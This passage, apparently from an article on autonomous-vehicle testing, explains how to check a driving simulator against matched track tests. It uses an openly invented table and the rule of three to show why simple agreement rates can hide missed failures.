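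Qualifying a simulation model against track tests is convincing for vehicle behavior that engineers can measure repeatedly, such as braking, steering and response time. It is much less convincing for human drivers in a merge, because track tests can't reproduce their behavior. A qualified vehicle model therefore isn't enough to justify a collision rate for crowded traffic.

### Paired tests that could settle the matter

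The most direct way to find out how far a simulator's results can be trusted is to run the same software through matching simulated and physical scenarios, with the same definition of failure for both. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for public collections of such pairs. The following invented results show why a report should include all four combinations of passing and failing in simulation and on the vehicle.

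| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 160 | 6 |
| Fails in simulation | 10 | 24 |

The simulator and track results match in 184 of 200 scenarios, or 92%. But the simulator misses 6 of the 30 physical failures, or 20%. Of the 34 failures it predicts, 24 recur on the track and 10 are false alarms. This simulator would be useful for finding faults, but a developer couldn't treat a simulated pass as strong evidence of safety.

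Agreement alone can be even more misleading when failures are rare. If the car failed two of the 200 physical tests but passed all 200 in simulation, the results would agree 99% of the time, even though the simulation missed both failures.

Testers should repeat simulated passes on the track as well as simulated failures. If they repeat only the failures, they can count false alarms but won't find scenarios that the planner passes in simulation and fails on the track. By the rule of three, about 300 independent simulated passes would have to succeed on the track, with no failures, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such passes would fail there. Some of the repeated passes should be close calls, where small errors matter most.

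Each scenario also needs several runs, both in simulation and on the physical car. The same car may stop 0.5 m short of an obstacle in one run and touch it in the next, and many simulators also produce random variation. Without repeated runs, testers could mistake this variation for an error in the simulator. When the simulated and physical results differ, testers can replace one simulated part at a time with measurements from the car. If using the measured braking response removes the difference, the simulated brakes were probably the cause.

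Human drivers can't repeat a merge exactly, so researchers need a different comparison for dense traffic. They could record several hundred real merges with a safety driver on board and simulate each one many times from the same starting positions. They could then compare how often other drivers yielded, how hard they braked and how many merges the car completed. Testing PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner this way would also help show which of the two nuPlan-R rankings is more accurate.

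The researchers would need to keep these recordings separate from the data used to tune the simulator. Otherwise, the simulator might reproduce the merges it was tuned on but still simulate new ones inaccurately.
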